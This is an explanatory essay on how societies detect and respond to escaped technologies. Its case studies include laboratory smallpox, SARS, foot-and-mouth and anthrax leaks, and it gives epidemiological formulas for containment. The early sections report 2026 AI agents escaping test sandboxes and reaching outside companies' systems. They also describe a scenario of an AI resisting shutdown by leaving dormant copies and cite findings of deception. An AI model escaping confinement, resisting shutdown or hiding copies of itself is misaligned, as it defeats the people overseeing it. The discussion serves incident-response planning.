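# How societies respond to escaped or uncontrolled technologies: containment, eradication, public fear and proportionality

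## What an escaped technology is and what a response consists of

Technologies sometimes escape the control of the people responsible for them. Laboratory viruses have infected people outside the laboratory, imported insects have bred in the wild, and engineered crops have turned up in food without approval. Computer worms have spread through networks their creators did not own. Reactors have released radioactive material, and in 2026 AI agents (programs that carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision) reached the systems of outside companies during tests that were meant to be closed. Each time, some combination of companies, regulators, governments, courts and volunteers had to work out how far the escape had gone, whether they could reverse it, and how much disruption the attempt was worth.

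A technology escapes when it spreads or acts outside the place, use or authority its keepers intended, whether by accident or through its own behaviour. A virus escapes its intended place when it leaves a laboratory on someone's clothes. Maize approved only as animal feed escapes its intended use when it ends up in a taco shell. An AI agent with permission to install software exceeds its authority when it enters another company's servers, even if the agent itself keeps running on its developer's computers.

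### Terms for keeping in, holding back and removing

Confinement is the set of barriers that keep a technology from escaping in the first place. For AI, the usual barrier is the sandbox. *What went wrong* (Gold, 2026) describes it as a closed environment where companies test a model, often with its safety guardrails removed. The OpenAI sandbox that failed in July 2026 had a narrow opening for installing software, and the agents reached the internet through an unknown flaw in that software.

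Containment means stopping further spread or harm after an escape, without necessarily removing what is already out. For example, a ban on carrying plants out of an infested district is containment, even though it does not kill the insects there. The IPPC Secretariat's *Explanatory document on ISPM 5* (2024), a glossary for the treaty on plant pests, defines containment similarly, as measures "in and around an infested area to prevent spread of a pest". Laboratory biologists and technology reporters often use the word for the barriers that prevent an escape, so a "containment breach" in a headline is usually a failure of confinement.

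Eradication is the removal of every self-sustaining instance from a defined area or network, so that control can end. Smallpox is the standard example, but public-health specialists disagree about how large the area must be. Dowdle, in *The Principles of Disease Elimination and Eradication*, reserves the word for a permanent worldwide reduction of infections to zero, after which intervention is no longer needed. The Carter Center, a charity that works against infectious diseases, also uses the worldwide sense. Dowdle uses "elimination" for reaching zero in one region while measures remain in place to prevent the infection's return. Under another definition, published by the CDC, the US public-health agency, a disease can be eradicated within a defined area, and control can stop once the risk of re-importation has gone. The regional sense suits escapes better because most of them begin in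 one place, and responders want to know whether they can clear it.

Nobody can directly observe that a pest is absent, so a declaration of eradication is only as reliable as the search behind it. In the IPPC Secretariat's glossary, a field is "free from" a pest when the pest is not present in numbers that official procedures can detect.

Suppression means keeping numbers or harm low indefinitely after giving up on eradication. Dowdle calls this "control" and gives the example of diarrhoeal disease, which health services hold at a tolerable level and which returns if they stop. Plant-health officials, however, use "control" for suppression, containment and eradication alike. Eradication costs a great deal for a limited time, while suppression may cost less each year but must be paid for indefinitely.

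Plant-health officials also distinguish between an incursion and establishment. An incursion is an isolated, recently detected population that they expect to survive for the immediate future but do not know to be established. Establishment means that the population will persist for the foreseeable future. Much of the urgency in a response comes from the hope of acting before an incursion becomes established.

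### Escapes that multiply

Viruses, insects, crops and computer worms reproduce, so a small remnant can rebuild the whole population. European lawmakers wanted common rules on engineered microbes partly because microbes released in one member state may reproduce and cross into others, according to a recital of the European Union's *Directive 2009/41/EC* (2009).

Two quantities describe the growth. The reproduction number, R, is the average number of new cases, offspring or infected machines that each existing one produces. At an R of 2, each infected person infects two more on average; spread dies out when R stays below 1. The doubling time is how long an unchecked escape takes to double in number. After a time *t*, the number of instances is the starting number multiplied by 2 to the power of (*t* / doubling time). Ten instances that double every week become 40 after two weeks and 160 after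 four, so responders who notice two weeks later face four times as many.

R counts offspring per generation, so it gives the speed of spread only when combined with the length of a generation. A moth that breeds once a year with an R of 2 doubles yearly, while a worm that finds its next two machines within minutes doubles in minutes. A legislature has time to fund a response to the moth, but the worm may reach most of the machines open to it before anyone can organize a response. Both R and generation length also depend on conditions at the time. Growth slows when fewer people without immunity remain for a virus to infect, or fewer unprotected machines for a worm, and responders try to bring about the same shortage on purpose.

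### Escapes that disperse

Radioactive material and toxic chemicals spread without multiplying. The quantity released never grows, so R does not apply, and a missed pocket of contamination can do harm where it lies but cannot start a new outbreak. Radioactive material also decays, so it has a half-life rather than a doubling time. Iodine-131 loses half its radioactivity in about eight days, so responders can wait for it to decay, but caesium-137 takes about thirty years, so they must dig it up or fence it off.

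When the escaped material cannot reproduce, responders first close the leak, because the total released grows every hour. They then keep people away from the material, or keep it out of water and food. Eradication in the strict sense hardly applies, since there is no self-sustaining population to end. Responders instead try to bring the concentration below an agreed level, and much of the argument after a nuclear accident is about what that level should be.

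### Escapes that act and adapt

An AI agent can choose its next step based on what it encounters, including the measures taken against it. Viruses and insects also adapt, as when a pest becomes resistant to a poison, but they do so by natural selection over generations, while an agent can try a different route within the hour. Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, bases a response plan on this difference. When the problem is systems interacting too fast for people to follow, he recommends automatic circuit-breakers like those that halt a stock exchange, because cutting the connection stops the process. When an AI system is working against its operators, he expects it to resist the response, for instance by leaving dormant copies on other devices, and recommends planned steps of increasing severity. This second scenario is so far mostly a projection from laboratory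 findings of deception and resistance to shutdown.

Some commentators object to the word "escape". ITPro's *The OpenAI and Anthropic containment breaches are a bit spooky* argues that the agents had no will and did what they had been set up to do, and that in Anthropic's case a miscommunication had left the test connected to the internet. The point about Anthropic matters because a wrong setting can be corrected. A response can set aside the question of will, but it has to account for what an agent does when one route is blocked. OpenAI's agents found and used a flaw that neither OpenAI nor the software's maker knew about.

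*“The AI Escaped” Is Four Different Stories* (Miner, 2026) distinguishes four events that headlines in 2026 lumped together: a sandbox that agents broke out of, a misconfigured evaluation, a failure in how a coding tool passed trust to its host computer, and a controlled study with a decoy. The controlled study is not an escape in the sense used here.

"Loss of control" also has several definitions. The strict one, which Gruetzemacher takes from the 2026 International AI Safety Report, covers AI systems that operate outside anyone's control where regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. Under this definition, an agent that breaks into a company has escaped, but control is not lost if its developer can still switch it off. Other definitions are much broader. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025)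 includes any failure of oversight to constrain an autonomous general-purpose system adequately, if the consequences are unintended and potentially catastrophic. A *Q&A* (2026) from the Institute for Security and Technology (IST), a US think tank, describes models departing from their authorised limits until an operator can no longer prevent undesired outcomes. By August, IST's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* (2026) had placed three incidents with OpenAI and Anthropic models at Level 2 of its loss-of-control scale. This looser use of the term does not mean that the companies could not regain control.

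The categories can overlap. An AI agent that copied itself onto other people's machines would both multiply and adapt, so responders would need to lower its R while it worked against them.

### The tasks of a response, and who does them

The work falls into seven tasks, roughly in this order.

1. Detect the escape. The operator (the laboratory, company or plant that kept the technology) is closest to it but may not see it first. According to Express Computer's *When the sandbox breaks*, Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, found the 2026 intrusion itself and went to law enforcement before it knew that an OpenAI test was responsible.
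2. Isolate what has got out. Operators can lock their own doors and disconnect their own machines. Only a government can usually close a road, quarantine a household or forbid farmers to move cattle.
3. Estimate how far the escape has spread and whether anyone can still stop it. Specialists in public agencies tend to do this, starting with what plant-health officials call a delimiting survey, which finds the edge of the infested area.
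4. Eradicate or suppress. Governments generally decide, because they pay and because the work takes officials onto other people's land or into their computers; courts grant or refuse permission where the law requires it.
5. Halt the source. An operator may stop of its own accord, a regulator may suspend a licence, and a government may impose a moratorium, a temporary halt to a whole kind of research, production or use.
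6. Inform the public. Operator and government share this task, and they do not always agree on what to disclose.
7. Review what happened, including whether the response was proportionate to the danger. Regulators and official inquiries do most of this, and courts settle who pays.

Real responses do not always follow this order. In a radiation leak, stopping the source comes before almost everything else, and public warnings cannot wait for task six if people need to stay indoors. But it is hard to lift containment safely before dealing with the threat, and Gruetzemacher points out that responders who do so are back where they started. He allows a contained AI system to survive for a time, just as an infested district may stay infested behind a cordon, so long as responders deal with the threat before they lift containment.

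Other fields divide the work more coarsely. Current guidance on computer incidents from NIST (2025), the US standards institute, uses a cycle of three stages (detect, respond and recover), with continuous improvement alongside them. Recovery is a separate stage because a company loses money while its systems are down.

European Union law requires users of engineered microbes to report accidents immediately. They must tell the authority the circumstances, the identity and quantity of the organisms, and whatever else it needs to assess the effects on health. Governments must consult other member states likely to be affected about their emergency plans, and must report the accident and their response measures to the Commission. AI had no such settled reporting process when its first public escapes occurred. Somani and colleagues found in 2025 that nobody had set clear thresholds for when a loss-of-control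 incident should trigger an emergency response, and Gold noted in July 2026 that no rules like those for dangerous viruses applied to AI agents.

### The main cases, and the ones nobody recorded

The nuclear rows below draw on AI Impacts' *Examples of Warning Signs* (2023), a list of events that changed policy on earlier technologies.

| Year | What escaped | Response | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
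| 1869 | Spongy moths, Massachusetts | State eradication campaign from 1890 | Campaign abandoned in 1900; moth spread widely |
| 1978 | Smallpox virus, Birmingham, England | Quarantine and vaccination of contacts | Two infections, one death, no further spread |
| 1979 | Radioactive gas and iodine, Three Mile Island | Tighter safety rules | Harm too small to measure; no new US plants begun for decades |
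| 1986 | Radioactive material, Chernobyl | Evacuation; two new treaties | Severe local harm; Italy closed its plants |
| 1988 | Morris worm, early internet | Programmers shared fixes | Mostly cleared within days |
| 2000 | StarLink maize, US food supply | Food recalls, grain buy-back | Traces dwindled over several years |
| 2007 | Foot-and-mouth virus, Pirbright, England | Culls and movement bans | Eradicated within months |
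| 2008 | Conficker worm, worldwide | Industry group blocked its control addresses | Spread curbed; infections lasted for years |
| 2011 | Radioactive material, Fukushima | Japan shut all its reactors | Some reopened; Germany chose to close its own |
| 2026 | OpenAI test agents | Hugging Face alerted law enforcement; OpenAI investigated | Internal data and credentials exposed |

These cases include only escapes that someone documented. Escapes that died out unnoticed are missing, and there may be many. Even a technology that multiplies well can fail at the start by bad luck, as when an insect lays its eggs in the wrong month. If each instance leaves a random number of offspring that averages two and follows a Poisson distribution (the usual one for independent chance events), the line from a single instance still dies out about one time in five.

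The table therefore cannot be used to estimate a success rate. Three eradications in ten cases would not show how likely the next escape is to be eradicated, because the total number of escapes is unknown. The record probably makes escapes look more dangerous than they typically are, because people tend to record the ones that cause harm or public alarm. It is better evidence of what happens once an escape has grown large enough to notice.

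Later writers add a second round of selection when they choose their examples. AI Impacts collected events that activists used to press for policy, so accidents that changed nothing were unlikely to be included. It also says it did not check whether some of its sources represent the wider literature. Vermeer (2024), in *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance*, chose nuclear technology, the internet, encryption and genetic engineering mainly because influential people were already proposing to copy their governance for AI, and concluded that none is a perfect analogue.

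The record of AI escapes already has the same gap. Express Computer reports that the unreleased OpenAI model in the Hugging Face case had escaped internal sandboxes in earlier safety tests, without attacking anyone outside. OpenAI disclosed those escapes separately, but it might well have kept them private if they had been the only ones.

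## Detecting and isolating a laboratory escape

The first person to see a laboratory escape is often a family doctor or a farmer, who has little reason to suspect a laboratory. A patient's fever and rash could have many common causes. Before a response can begin, someone has to suspect the rare disease, confirm it, and connect it to a place that keeps the organism. In the English Midlands in 1966, doctors mistook smallpox for chickenpox for about ten weeks, so nobody was looking for a source. Sometimes the harm is obvious and only the source is unknown, as at Hugging Face in 2026.

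Once someone has linked an illness to a laboratory, responders close the site and look for everyone already exposed. The time they have depends on the incubation period, which runs from infection to the first symptoms. For smallpox this is usually 10 to 12 days, and vaccination within three days of exposure generally protects, so health workers can often prevent the illness if they find exposed people quickly. There was no vaccine for SARS, the severe respiratory disease that spread from China in 2002 and 2003, so people exposed to it could only wait in isolation.

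### Birmingham, day by day

Janet Parker was a 40-year-old medical photographer who worked one floor above a smallpox laboratory at the University of Birmingham Medical School. The world's last known natural case had occurred in Somalia in October 1977, and the World Health Organization (WHO) was about to certify that the disease was gone. The dates below come from the official inquiry report, *Investigation into the Cause of the 1978 Birmingham Smallpox Occurrence* (Shooter, 1980), and from *Smallpox in Non-Endemic Countries*, a chapter of a history of the eradication campaign.

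| 1978 | Event |
|---|---|
| 11 August | Parker goes to work with a headache and muscle pains |
| 15–16 August | A rash appears; her doctor prescribes an antibiotic |
| 18 August | His partner takes the rash for a drug reaction and stops the antibiotic |
| 21 August | Parker moves to her parents' house |
| 24 August | Her parents' doctor sends her to hospital; an electron microscope shows pox viruses that evening; at 10 p.m. she enters an isolation hospital |
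| 25 August | The authorities order the laboratory to close |
| 28 August | A local committee starts looking for the source |
| 30 August | The government appoints Shooter to investigate |
| 5 September | Parker's father, under observation as a contact, dies of a heart attack |
| 7 September | Her mother develops smallpox |
| 11 September | Parker dies |
| 22 September | Her mother leaves hospital, recovered |

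Thirteen days passed between the first symptoms and the diagnosis. The doctors mistook the rash for a reaction to antibiotics, an ordinary mistake since antibiotics often cause rashes and Britain had seen no smallpox for five years. The response began within hours of the diagnosis. The university's smallpox laboratory was also the regional diagnostic laboratory, so its head, Henry Bedson, examined the samples himself.

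Health officials identified about 290 people who might have met Parker while she was ill, vaccinated them all and kept them under surveillance at home. The BBC's *How smallpox claimed its final victim* lists among them the ambulance staff, the hospital chaplain and a man who had come to fix a bedpan washer. Eight people with fevers or rashes went into hospital as a precaution, but none had smallpox. Doctors eventually put almost all of these illnesses down to the vaccine, which can cause a fever and so made real cases harder to spot. Officials also checked the records of local deaths in June and July, in case Parker had caught the disease from an earlier, undetected patient, but found no suspicious death.

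Parker's mother, Hilda Whitcomb, was vaccinated on 24 August, three days after her daughter moved in, but still fell mildly ill. She was the only person to catch smallpox from Parker, and *Cases of high consequence infectious diseases identified in the UK, 1962–2023* lists her as the last person known to have contracted it.

Shooter praised the speed of the local health staff and thought they had helped prevent a far wider spread, but his team did not investigate the containment measures. It also helped that Parker had been at home for almost all of her illness and went straight from one hospital to an isolation hospital on the day of her diagnosis.

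The 1972 smallpox outbreak in Yugoslavia began with a traveller, not a laboratory, but it suggests how badly those thirteen days could have gone. A young teacher with unrecognised smallpox passed through four medical facilities in about a week, and staff at one showed him to students as an unusual reaction to penicillin. He infected 38 people, eight of whom died. By the time doctors recognised the outbreak, the traveller had been home for four weeks. There were 175 cases and 35 deaths, and the government vaccinated 18 million people in three weeks because it could not trace the teacher's thousands of contacts.

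### The dispute over the route

The source of Parker's infection is much more certain than how the virus reached her. Virologists compared the virus from Parker with the laboratory's stocks and could not distinguish it from a strain called Abid, taken from a three-year-old boy in Pakistan in 1970. The Birmingham laboratory had received Abid in May 1978 and was handling it on 24 and 25 July, which fits the date of her illness. There was no other known source from which she could have caught smallpox.

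The laboratory's own rules required staff to do all open work with the virus inside a ventilated safety cabinet. Shooter's team found the cabinet in good order, but it was too small for the work, and staff harvested virus on the open bench, sometimes from as many as 90 dishes in a session. They changed their gowns once a week, and kept the same gown and gloves on when they went to an outer room afterwards to use the centrifuge and the freezer.

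Investigators released tracer substances in the laboratory to see where airborne virus might have gone. When the door of the smallpox room was open, tracer drifted into the outer room and then up a service duct to a room on the floor above. Parker used a telephone in that room, a few feet from the duct, several times a day. On 25 July she placed an unusually large number of orders for photographic supplies.

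Shooter concluded that the duct was the most probable route, mainly because it could explain why Parker alone fell ill. He also considered whether a vaccinated colleague, who went into the outer room on most days, might have carried the virus on hands or clothes when visiting Parker once or twice in the last week of July. But he knew of no proven case in which smallpox had spread through the air from laboratory cultures, and neither route seemed able to deliver a large dose unless there had been an accident that nobody noticed or remembered.

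The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), the national safety regulator, prosecuted the university. The magistrates dismissed the case without publishing their reasons, and the university took the outcome to mean that it was not at fault and that much of Shooter's assessment was wrong. Shooter delivered his report in December 1978, but the government did not publish it until July 1980, when it was assured that no legal obstacle remained. Other laboratories that held dangerous organisms therefore waited nineteen months for the full account.

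Mortimer (2018), in a review of Mark Pallen's book on the outbreak, relates a simpler explanation. Forty years later, someone close to the events implied to Pallen that Parker had probably gone into one of the pox laboratories. This would fit an earlier case in London, in which a technician caught smallpox after watching colleagues at work. But nobody offered evidence of such a visit in 1978, Shooter found none, and Parker was too ill to interview. A hint after four decades is weak evidence, and the tests behind the duct theory showed only that air could travel that route. The question hardly mattered for the people tracing contacts, because closing the whole suite cut off every route, but it matters more for prevention, because sealing ducts would not stop an unrecorded visitor.

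The investigators were also close to the people they were investigating. Bedson sat on the local committee that looked for the source. He died on 7 September after an apparent suicide attempt. Four of the six members of Shooter's inquiry belonged to the Dangerous Pathogens Advisory Group, which had advised in 1976 that the laboratory was suitable for smallpox work. Such overlap is hard to avoid when few people understand an organism, since most of them will have worked with it or inspected those who did.

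### Finding the remaining stocks

The outbreak made the remaining laboratory stocks of smallpox virus look like the main threat to eradication. WHO had already begun to reduce them. According to *Potential Sources for a Return of Smallpox*, another chapter of the same history, WHO staff wrote to governments and to 823 laboratories in 1975 and searched scientific papers for signs of work with the virus. They found 75 laboratories that held it, 57 of which had destroyed their stocks or handed them over by July 1977.

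Most of the reduction in the number of laboratories holding smallpox virus came before Parker fell ill, but the number still fell from 13 at the end of 1978 to seven a year later. The WHO historians credit the outbreak, Bedson's death and the press coverage with changing the minds of several European directors. *Evaluation of smallpox vaccination policy* (Arita and Breman, 1979) described a plan to leave no more than four laboratories by 1980. Reaching that target took about a year longer than planned, and by the end of 1983 only the centres in Atlanta and Moscow remained.

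These counts depended on laboratories knowing what was in their freezers. Some virologists told WHO in good faith that they had no smallpox virus and later found some. In 1979 forgotten stocks turned up in California and Tanzania.

### What a missed contact or a missed outbreak costs

Smallpox escaped from a London laboratory in 1973. A technician at the London School of Hygiene and Tropical Medicine fell ill on 11 March, eleven days after she had watched staff in the pox laboratory harvest virus on an open bench. She spent six days in a general hospital ward before a colleague examined scrapings from her skin under an electron microscope. Health officials then vaccinated and monitored the contacts they could identify, but they missed the woman in the next bed and the son and daughter-in-law who had been visiting her. The couple became ill on 30 March, and both died.

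The Medical Officer of Health for Harrow (1973) described the case of a "Mr. & Mrs. H", evidently the missed couple. Officials there counted 231 primary contacts and 1,969 secondary contacts. Of the primary contacts, 147 were connected with the Red Lion, presumably a pub. The officials carried out 3,050 vaccinations, sealed the couple's bedroom, confined the two remaining members of the household to the house and supplied them with food. Most of this work would probably have been unnecessary if the original tracers had spoken to one more patient on the ward.

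In 1966 tracing began only after the disease was well established. A photographer at the Birmingham medical school became ill on 18 February, eleven days after the laboratory below his studio had been working with variola minor, a mild form of smallpox. Parker would use the same studio and darkroom twelve years later. Doctors took many of the early cases for chickenpox or influenza. By the time they recognised smallpox, at the end of April, it had passed through at least four generations of patients. It reached Wales and Lancashire and infected a little over 70 people, none of whom died.

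Shooter's team found no sign of a formal inquiry into how the photographer had caught smallpox. People assumed the infection had come from overseas, where the disease was still common. An American observer noted at the time that nobody had examined the ventilation between the two departments. The head of the virology department worried that his laboratory was responsible and asked two outside experts to inspect it; both were satisfied. The link to the laboratory is still only suspected, but a proper inquiry in 1966 would have had reason to look at the ducts, the visitors and the vaccination of staff upstairs, all of which Shooter had to examine after Parker's death.

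### Why only Beijing produced a chain of SARS cases

SARS escaped from laboratories three times after health authorities had stopped the original epidemic. In two of those episodes, the infected person did not infect anyone else.

In Singapore in August 2003, a graduate student studying West Nile virus caught SARS from contaminated laboratory material. He had no reason to think he had been exposed. He developed a fever on 26 August and went into hospital about a week later, and tests then identified the virus. In *Containing the accidental laboratory escape of potential pandemic influenza viruses*, Merler, Ajelli and colleagues (2013) report that tracing identified 84 contacts: 8 in his household, 2 in the community, 32 at the hospital and 42 at work. The authorities quarantined 25 of them at home and closed both laboratories where he had worked, and no one else fell ill.

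In Taipei that December, a scientist at a military laboratory cleaned up spilled waste from SARS experiments. He then flew to a conference in Singapore and developed a fever on the day he returned. He stayed at home for almost a week before going to hospital, reportedly because he feared disgracing his institute. Singapore quarantined about 70 people who had been near him. Again there were no further cases.

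The Beijing SARS infections began at the National Institute of Virology in March 2004. A graduate student fell ill on 25 March, travelled by train between Beijing and her home province of Anhui, and spent several days in a Beijing hospital as a pneumonia patient. Her mother, who helped care for her, caught SARS and died. A nurse at the hospital also caught it and infected five more people. A second researcher at the institute fell ill on 17 April. The Chinese authorities did not announce a suspected case until 22 April, four weeks after the student's first symptoms, and closed the institute the next day. The total was nine cases and one death, with close to a thousand contacts under observation.

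The difference was largely where each patient was when most infectious. People with SARS infect others mainly when they are seriously ill, and Merler and colleagues treat spread from people without symptoms as negligible. The scientist in Taipei spent his first days of illness at home, and the Singapore student reached a hospital that had dealt with SARS only months before. The student in Beijing received close care from people who did not know she had SARS. A quicker diagnosis there would probably have protected the nurse's five contacts, and closing the institute in early April might have prevented the second researcher's infection.

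Chance may also help explain why the Singapore and Taipei cases infected nobody else. During the 2003 epidemic, most SARS patients infected nobody, while a few infected dozens, so two cases without onward spread are not strong evidence that contact tracing worked. In Beijing, investigators also found that staff had taken virus out of the high-security laboratory without confirming that the treatment meant to kill it had worked. This failure of confinement made repeated infections likely.

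### A leak through the drains at Pirbright

Foot-and-mouth disease rarely infects people, but it spreads fast among cattle, sheep and pigs. On 2 August 2007 a farmer in Surrey reported sick cattle. Tests confirmed the disease the next day, and the government banned the movement of livestock throughout Great Britain. By the following day scientists had matched the virus to a strain that dated from a 1967 outbreak and no longer circulated in animals. The publicly funded Institute for Animal Health and the vaccine manufacturer Merial were both using that strain in their laboratories on a shared site at Pirbright, a few miles from the farm.

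This outbreak was identified much faster than any of the smallpox cases. Farmers recognized the disease from the disastrous epidemic of 2001, and the law required them to report it and entitled them to compensation for slaughtered animals. The strain also indicated the source.

HSE investigators concluded that the virus had probably left through the site's drains. Waste from the laboratories received a first chemical treatment, which did not reliably kill everything, and then ran through underground pipes to a final treatment plant. The pipes were old, with cracks, tree roots and unsealed manholes. July had been very wet, and contaminated water had probably risen into the soil. Lorries from nearby building work carried mud off the site along a road past the first farm. The investigators could not be certain which laboratory the virus came from, although Merial had been growing far more of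 it.

Responsibility for the drains was unclear. The institute ran the site, and Merial, its tenant, sent waste through the same system. The environment ministry licensed both laboratories and was also one of the institute's main customers. All three had known for years that the drains needed work but had failed to agree on who would pay for it. Later reviews recommended that the ministry stop regulating such laboratories, so that the licensing body would no longer depend on the work it inspected.

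Officials detected the outbreak quickly but did not find every infected farm. The government lifted its restrictions after two farms were infected in August, and on 12 September the disease reappeared about twelve miles away. Genetic comparison showed that it had survived on a farm where nobody had noticed it. The outbreak eventually reached eight farms. Officials slaughtered more than 1,500 animals, and Iain Anderson's review for the government (2008) put the cost at £47 million to the state and over £100 million to the livestock industry. It is unclear how much of these losses came from the one missed farm, but the missed infection led to a second national ban on moving livestock at the height of the autumn sales.

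### The false explanation at Sverdlovsk

On 2 April 1979, anthrax spores escaped from a military microbiology facility in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk (now Yekaterinburg). Ken Alibek, a former senior official in the Soviet biological weapons programme, later wrote that workers had removed a clogged filter and not replaced it, though he was not there. People downwind began to fall ill two days later. Local doctors did not know what they were treating until pathologists recognised anthrax about a week after the first cases.

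Anthrax does not normally pass from person to person, so the number of people exposed in Sverdlovsk was fixed on the day of the release. Inhaled spores can lie in the lungs for weeks before they cause disease, and some patients fell ill more than a month after the release. Antibiotics taken during that time can prevent the disease. If the military had told the city's doctors where the wind had carried the spores, the doctors could have given antibiotics to the people most at risk. Instead, officials began a mass vaccination programme in mid-April, and fire crews washed down buildings and trees.

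The Soviet government blamed the anthrax on meat from infected animals. This was plausible, since the disease did occur in livestock in the region, and some Western scientists, including the Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson, thought it might be true. The KGB, the Soviet security service, had taken the hospital records.

After the Soviet Union collapsed, Meselson and a team of American and Russian colleagues went to Sverdlovsk to test the claim that contaminated meat had caused the outbreak. Pathologists who had kept their own notes and tissue samples showed them chest damage typical of inhaled anthrax, which the meat would not explain. The team then visited relatives and survivors, using a list of the dead and the dates on gravestones, and asked where each victim had lived and worked in early April 1979. In *The Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak of 1979* (1994), Meselson, Guillemin and colleagues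 identified 77 patients, 66 of whom had died.

When the team mapped the victims' daytime locations, most fell in a narrow strip that ran from the military facility to the southern edge of the city, about four kilometres away. Sheep and cattle had died in villages farther along the same line, up to 50 kilometres out. The team checked weather records and found that on 2 April the wind had blown steadily along the strip. Cases caused by tainted meat would have clustered where the meat was sold or cooked, rather than along the path of the wind. By then Boris Yeltsin, the Russian president, who had been the Communist Party's chief in Sverdlovsk in 1979, had acknowledged that the military was responsible.

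### Lanzhou's year of waiting

Between 24 July and 20 August 2019, a factory in Lanzhou, China, used expired disinfectant while making an animal vaccine against brucellosis, a bacterial disease of livestock that gives people fever and joint pain and can become chronic. The disinfectant failed to sterilise the factory's waste gas, and the wind carried live bacteria over the neighbourhood, including a veterinary research institute.

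Nobody outside the factory appears to have noticed until late November, when students at the institute tested positive. On 26 December the authorities announced that the factory was the source and that 181 people at the institute had antibodies to the bacteria. The city's health commission did not publish wider results until September 2020, more than a year after the leak. Of 21,847 people tested, 3,245 were positive, and further testing that autumn raised the number above 10,000. No deaths were reported, and many of these people may never have been seriously ill, since a positive antibody test shows only exposure.

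The delay did not make this outbreak grow, because brucellosis very rarely spreads between people and the leak had ended in August. The people it put at risk were those already infected. Several weeks of antibiotics usually cure the disease, but late treatment brings a greater risk of lasting pain, and for months residents with aches and fevers had no particular reason to ask for a test. The Covid-19 epidemic, which occupied Chinese health officials from January 2020, and the time needed to test tens of thousands of people may excuse some of the delay, but they do not explain why the public heard so little between December and September.

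### Reasons for staying silent

The Soviet government had the strongest motive for secrecy. It had joined the 1972 convention banning biological weapons, and an honest account of Sverdlovsk would have exposed a programme that the treaty forbade. Doctors needed to know where the spores had gone, but telling them would have risked revealing the programme. The motives in Lanzhou were probably more ordinary. The factory faced compensation claims and the loss of its licence, and local officials in China have often feared that their superiors would punish them for bad news. These are inferences, because nobody involved has publicly explained why the figures took so long.

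A worker can stay silent for smaller reasons. The scientist in Taipei delayed because of what a diagnosis would mean for his institute. *The Consequences of a Lab Escape of a Potential Pandemic Pathogen* (Klotz and Sylvester, 2014) cites four infections in registered American laboratories between 2004 and 2010 that had gone undetected or unreported. Merler and colleagues note that the 11 laboratory infections reported to the CDC over the same years caused no deaths and did not spread to other people. This is reassuring about most accidents, but it also means that a worker who doesn't report a fever will usually not be found out.

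Often people accept a natural explanation that suits everyone, and nobody lies. Imported smallpox was a reasonable guess in 1966, as was tainted meat in the Urals, and an operator who accepts such a guess need not ask whether it is to blame. Outsiders then have trouble telling concealment from an honest mistake until someone investigates, as Meselson's team did in the Urals thirteen years after the outbreak. A rule that makes reporting automatic removes some of this discretion. The response to the Pirbright escape worked comparatively well because the first report came from a farmer, who had a legal duty to report, could expect compensation for his cattle, and had no stake in the laboratory.

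Even if everyone reported honestly, some escapes would go unnoticed. Merler and colleagues simulated influenza escapes and found that 5 to 15 per cent went undetected, even though they assumed close monitoring around the laboratory. These escapes were missed because the first infected worker had no noticeable symptoms and passed the virus to a stranger.

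## Calculating whether spread can still be stopped

Once responders know that something has escaped, they have to judge whether isolating cases and tracing contacts can end the spread, or whether they need harsher measures. The answer depends on whether isolation and tracing can push the reproduction number, R, below 1. Epidemiologists can estimate this with a short formula once they have rough figures from the first cases. Computer-security researchers have worked out similar limits for worms.

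### Isolating the cases people can see

Fraser, Riley and colleagues (2004) derived the formula in *Factors that make an infectious disease outbreak controllable* to explain why simple measures had worked against SARS a year earlier and to predict whether they would work against the next new disease.

The formula starts from R0, the reproduction number when nobody is immune and nobody is responding. Some of the infections in R0 happen before the patient has symptoms, or come from people who never develop any. Call this share θ (theta). The remaining share, 1 − θ, happens after symptoms appear, and isolation can only prevent infections in this part, because until then nobody knows whom to isolate. If isolation prevents a fraction e of them, each case still infects, on average,

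R0 × (1 − e(1 − θ))

other people. Isolation is enough when this number is below 1.

For a disease with an R0 of 3 and a θ of 0.1, the condition is 3 × (1 − 0.9e) < 1, so 0.9e must exceed two thirds, and e must exceed about 0.74. Health workers therefore need to prevent roughly three quarters of the infections that patients would cause after falling ill, which is demanding but possible.

If R0 stays at 3 but θ rises to 0.5, even perfect isolation (e = 1) leaves 3 × 0.5 = 1.5 new infections per case, so the outbreak keeps growing. In general, isolation alone can succeed only if θ is smaller than 1/R0, which means the average case must infect fewer than one person before showing symptoms.

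Delays in isolating patients raise θ, because Fraser and colleagues count all transmission before isolation as part of it. If patients wait two days before going to hospital, isolation cannot prevent the infections they cause in those two days, just as it cannot prevent those they caused before falling ill. If delay raises θ from 0.1 to 0.3 in the first example, the required e rises from 0.74 to 0.95, and at a θ of one third isolation can no longer stop the spread.

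Getting R just below 1 may not be enough. Each existing case leads, on average, to a total of 1/(1 − R) cases, including itself, before the chain ends. That total is two when R is 0.5 and ten when R is 0.9. At an R of 0.9, an outbreak with 1,000 current cases would therefore produce about 9,000 more before it ended.

### Four diseases compared

Fraser and colleagues estimated both quantities from published studies of four diseases.

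| Disease | R0 | θ | Prospects for control |
|---|---|---|---|
| SARS | 2 to 4 | Below 0.11 | Effective isolation is enough |
| Smallpox | 4 to 10 | 0 to 0.2 | Isolation may fail alone but works with contact tracing |
| Pandemic influenza | Below 21 | 0.3 to 0.5 | Very difficult even with both |
| HIV | Above 1, up to about 5 | Above 0.8 | Neither would have done much early on |

For SARS, the formula requires an e between about 0.56 and 0.84, depending on R0. Smallpox spreads more readily, but a patient infects few people before the rash appears. With an R0 of 4, the favourable end of the range, and a θ of 0.2, isolation that is 90 per cent effective leaves an R of 1.12, close enough to 1 for a modest amount of contact tracing to bring it below 1. Other researchers had recently reached more pessimistic conclusions about smallpox. According to Fraser and colleagues, this was largely because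 they had assumed that much more of the spread happened before symptoms.

The upper limit for influenza comes from a 1978 outbreak in a boys' boarding school, where pupils lived at very close quarters, so it is a poor guide to spread in a city. Past influenza pandemics had an R0 of roughly 1.3 to 2. With an R0 of 2 and a θ of 0.4, isolation at 90 per cent would in theory just stop the spread, with an R of 0.92. But this assumes that patients isolate as soon as they feel ill. Someone who develops a fever at work may stay until the end of the day, and those few hours matter when the disease passes from one person to the next in about three days.

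### What contact tracing adds

Contact tracing can prevent infections that isolation can't, because it finds people before they have symptoms. If tracers quarantine a patient's contacts in time, those who turn out to be infected don't pass the disease on.

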